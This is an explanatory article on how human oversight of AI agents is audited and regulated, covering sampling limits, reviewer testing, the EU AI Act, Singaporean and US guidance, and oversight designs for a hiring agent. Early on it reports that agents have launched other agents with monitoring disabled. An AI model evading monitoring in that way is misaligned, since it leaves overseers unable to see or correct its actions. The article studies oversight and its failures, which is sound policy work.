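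Random sampling is an impractical way to find very rare disasters. If one action in a million were catastrophic, an auditor would need to review about three million actions for a 95% chance of including one, which would take 25,000 hours at 30 seconds each. OpenAI tested the safety of Auto-review on synthetic cases because its internal traffic contained too few of the dangerous situations it was worried about. Synthetic tests can show how a safeguard responds to disasters that someone has imagined, but not how often disasters will happen.

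A random sample also covers only the actions that someone recorded. If 5% of actions left no record and 0.1% of the rest were harmful, the overall rate of harm could be anything from just under 0.1% to about 5%. Agents may cause such gaps themselves. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched other agents with monitoring disabled. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) reduces this risk in its tests by taking evidence from channels that the agents can't alter, including records of every tool call and snapshots of the system before and after the task. Auditors should count actions with missing records separately instead of treating them as safe. Bodkin and colleagues use the grade "Unable to Assess", which holds up the work until the audit can take place.

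Finally, testing reviewers involves monitoring them. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends recording each oversight decision with the reviewer's identity, reasons and the time. Such records can show who was responsible, but they also make it easy to rank employees on very little evidence. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors on average could easily score anywhere from 40% to 80% on a test of 20 seeded errors. At EU airports, screeners with low scores must retrain and pass a test before resuming work, and Buser and colleagues' results suggest that making such a decision fairly takes hundreds of insertions per person.

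Bodkin and colleagues would bar companies from using a failed audit for discipline or performance reviews. They also expect audits to make people more careful, citing a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. An organisation can get most of the benefit without scoring each reviewer, because it can correct the error rate using the pooled catch rate of all its reviewers.

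## What laws and official guidance ask of human oversight

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the main official guidance in Singapore and the United States requires a person to approve every action an agent takes. The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee certain systems but leaves most of the method open, and the Singaporean and US guidance is voluntary. A company is therefore unlikely to break these rules just by dropping per-action approval, but it is harder to say whether its replacement is good enough.

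### Which agents the AI Act covers

The AI Act's oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include safety components of regulated products and systems with a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Annex III lists screening job applicants, for example, but not fixing software tests.

It is less clear whether general-purpose agents count as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an agent does if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes them. A company that adapts a general-purpose agent for hiring can also become subject to the provider's duties.

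Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human approver doesn't change whether a system counts as high-risk, because that depends on the system's purpose. Human involvement can help show that a system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but a provider can't gain an exemption just by requiring someone to sign off. Dividing the work among several agents doesn't avoid the classification either, because linked agents that serve one high-risk purpose count as a single system. The guidelines won't be binding even when final, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

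### What an overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the law as amended to July 2026, lists what the provider of a high-risk system must enable its overseers to do:

| Ability | Example for an agent that screens job applicants |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor it for anomalies | The recruiter can see a sudden rise in rejections |
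| Remain aware of automation bias | The recruiter knows that a confident ranking may sway them |
| Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows what a score of 80 measures |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter can put a rejected applicant back on the shortlist |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | The recruiter can halt the agent without leaving records half-changed |

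Article 14 requires overseers to have these abilities, but not to use them on every output. It requires the abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The powers to reverse an output and to stop the system make the most sense for a system that acts without waiting for permission.

An agent can still act too fast for an overseer to use these powers. For example, an overseer can't override an email that the agent sent before anyone could read it. An agent is also harder to stop safely than a program that only produces scores, because halting an agent halfway through a database change may leave the data in a worse state than letting it finish.

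Article 14's wording on automation bias is weak. It requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias, but awareness doesn't necessarily prevent it, and the article sets no minimum share of harmful outputs that reviewers must catch. A provider could explain automation bias in the manual and train every reviewer, and the reviewers could still miss most of the harmful outputs.

The Act does require prior confirmation for one use, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the organisation using the system acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. The two people confirm only the identification, not every step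 the software takes. The explicit rule for this one use is good evidence that Article 14 does not require prior confirmation for others.

The Act also places duties on the deployer, the organisation that uses a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if the system may present a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Otherwise the deployer may organise oversight as it likes, within the measures the provider has specified. Article 26 sets no limit on how many decisions one person can review in an hour, so a reviewer given too many would have to argue that they lacked "necessary support".

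### Later dates and unfinished standards

None of these duties applies yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* says that amendments published in July 2026 moved the start for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems that are regulated products or their safety components, the start moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the changes, says compliance had become more burdensome than expected, partly because technical standards and national authorities' preparations were late.

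The European Commission has said it will publish separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a guideline on Article 14. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are also preparing a general *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), with a draft open for comment until February 2026.

A European standard could settle more of what the Act requires. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German edition of a draft standard on human oversight, which was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. Once the EU formally adopts such a standard as a route to compliance, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers.

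The draft's table of contents divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also lists sections on overload, on cases where real-time intervention isn't technically feasible, and on testing for automation bias. The drafters evidently expect some oversight to happen after the fact, and testing for automation bias would go further than the awareness of it that Article 14 mentions. But the draft may change before adoption, and the list of categories doesn't show which one is sufficient for a given agent.

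Regulators will also need a way to tell whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that a checklist is easy to apply but may not show that oversight reduces risk. A checklist could confirm that a stop button exists, for instance, without showing that anyone would press it in time. The paper adds that it is unclear how often to re-evaluate oversight.

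### Singapore, the United States and the 2026 consensus

Singapore has written guidance specifically for agents. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), lists the framework's four parts: limiting what agents can do, making people meaningfully accountable for them, applying technical controls, and helping users take responsibility. The government released version 1.5 in May 2026 after consulting more than 60 organisations, according to GlobalBiz Outlook's *Singapore Strengthens AI Governance with New Agentic AI Framework Update*.

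A framework from IMDA, Singapore's regulator for information and media technology, recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Unusual behaviour by the agent and limits set by the user can also trigger a request for approval. The framework says organisations have to adapt the "human-in-the-loop" to deal with automation bias, and should regularly audit whether human oversight still works. It is more specific than Article 14 of the EU AI Act about when to ask a person, and it covers coding agents as well as hiring agents, but it is voluntary.

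The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a separate document by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sets research priorities and describes industry practice but has no legal force. Its companion report on agents says that humans cannot approve every action in long, complex tasks. It recommends that they instead make decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The options include approval checkpoints, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight. When agents hand work to other agents, the report says, whoever runs the coordinating system should keep oversight consistent.

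The consensus also recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, so that its autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". This approach suits frequent, reversible actions better than rare and very damaging ones, because a clean record is weak evidence that an agent will handle the latter safely.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The 2023 version recommends that organisations define, assess and document their processes for human oversight, separate the roles of people and AI systems, and have a way to override or deactivate a system that behaves outside its intended use. Organisations decide for themselves how often a person must approve an AI system's actions. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also consulted on the security of AI agents and received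 responses in March 2026.

The Singapore Consensus summarises several of those responses. Microsoft argued that agents should escalate only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people, and cited the approval feature in its Copilot Studio product as an example. Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both called approval fatigue a core weakness. All three companies sell agents and benefit from fewer interruptions. Their submissions show what the industry wants from US guidance. The consensus also draws on these companies' practices, so its agreement with them is not independent confirmation.

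*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report prepared for the Australian government, lists as one failure mode oversight that becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene. It also warns that when agents from several organisations interact, each organisation's controls may cover only part of the system. For example, a recruiter could stop their own company's agent, but not the job board's agent that is already acting on its messages.

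### Three designs for a hiring agent

Suppose a company's agent handles 2,000 job applications and rejects 1,600 of them, 32 by mistake. Screening job applications is a high-risk use, so Articles 14 and 26 would apply from December 2027. No court has applied them to agents, so what follows is an interpretation of the text.

Under tiered escalation, the agent requests missing documents and schedules interviews on its own, and a recruiter approves each rejection. This plausibly satisfies the requirement that oversight match the risk, because the recruiter reviews the decisions that affect applicants most. But reviewing 1,600 rejections at 30 seconds each would take more than 13 hours. A company that allowed one working day for this would have trouble arguing that it had given the recruiter the necessary support.

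The recruiter must also be able to monitor how the system operates as a whole. If the agent gave some applicants only an hour to send a missing document, it could effectively reject them without sending the recruiter a rejection to approve. The company would therefore need to let the recruiter inspect actions in the low-risk tier too. The law does not specify how many harmful actions the sorting may put in the wrong tier.

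**An automated reviewer with human appeal.** A second model checks each rejection, and applicants can appeal to the recruiter. The model could be a safeguard that the provider builds in. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* notes that the Act's preamble calls for built-in constraints that the system cannot override, where appropriate. But Article 14 requires oversight by "natural persons", so the model can't be the overseer. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the agent and its reviewer would probably count as one system, because together they influence the hiring decision. A person would then have to oversee the reviewer too.

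Appeals help only when people make them. If the reviewer stopped half of the 32 mistakes and a quarter of the remaining 16 applicants appealed successfully, 12 people would still be wrongly rejected. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. That notice lets people appeal, but it doesn't make them likely to. This design is more likely to comply if a person also monitors the pattern of decisions and can stop the agent.

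Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them in certain cases, such as with explicit consent, and people can then generally ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Offering an appeal, however, doesn't make an otherwise prohibited decision lawful. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that an automated score can itself be a decision covered by Article 22 if a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, Article 22 may still apply when a recruiter accepts every automated rejection unread.

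**Sampled review.** The recruiter checks a random 5% of the rejections after the agent has sent them. This could count as oversight "during the period in which they are in use", because the system is still in use. The draft European standard also includes retrospective review. But a sample of 80 would probably contain only one or two of the 32 mistakes. The recruiter could reverse those while the job was still open, but about 30 people would remain wrongly rejected.

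The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene before an output takes effect. It also recommends giving reviewers enough time. Its paper gives reason to doubt that sampling alone would suffice for decisions that are hard to reverse, though it is not a ruling on Article 14. Sampling is easier to justify for minor outputs, such as the order of interviews, and as a check on the other two designs. How large a sample must be, and how soon someone must review it, remains unsettled.

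For a coding agent outside the high-risk categories, Article 14 would permit any of the three designs or no human review. Other laws and contracts may require more, but the Act's oversight rules are not a reason for a developer to keep approving commands.

### How a human reviewer can excuse a bad system

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and argues that they share two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. Second, the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. A public and democratic review would then decide whether to allow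 the algorithm.

The Commission's draft guidelines partly answer this objection, because adding an approver doesn't exempt a system from the high-risk rules. But the problem can still recur under Article 14 if authorities accept a stop button and a training course as proof of effective oversight. Green's argument concerns government algorithms, and a public vote on every company's agent would be impractical. But Green's demand for evidence applies equally to companies. Before relying on reviewers, a company could test whether they catch mistakes.

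In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish makes the related argument that human operators can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology and its makers, even when the operators had little control. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on the operators. A light in the control room had led them to believe that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent.

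The invoice example could end the same way. The log would show that a named reviewer approved sending report.csv to the auditor. But the prompt gave the reviewer no sign that the file contained restricted data. An investigator who looked only at the approval would blame the reviewer and miss the choices that made the mistake likely, such as what the prompt showed and how many requests the reviewer had to answer.

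### Why keep a named decision-maker

Neither argument shows that organisations should remove people from important decisions. If no named person is responsible for rejecting a job applicant, the recruiter may blame the agent, the company may blame the software provider, and the provider may blame the company's settings. A named person with authority can hear the applicant's complaint, explain the decision and change it.

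Some decisions also depend on value judgments, which catching more errors wouldn't settle. A company may have to choose between the applicant with more experience and the one more likely to stay, or decide whether to make an exception for someone who missed a deadline because of illness. An organisation can reasonably want a person to be responsible for such choices even if a model makes fewer factual mistakes.

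The person also needs enough control to be fairly held responsible. Article 26's requirements of competence, authority and support are a useful minimum if "support" includes time, relevant information and freedom to refuse. A reviewer who would be penalized for slowing the agent down has little authority, whatever their job title.

Responsibility should extend to whoever designed the oversight. In the hiring example, the recruiter can be held responsible for an appeal they had time to investigate, but the manager who assigned one recruiter to approve 1,600 rejections in a day should be held responsible for the ones nobody read.
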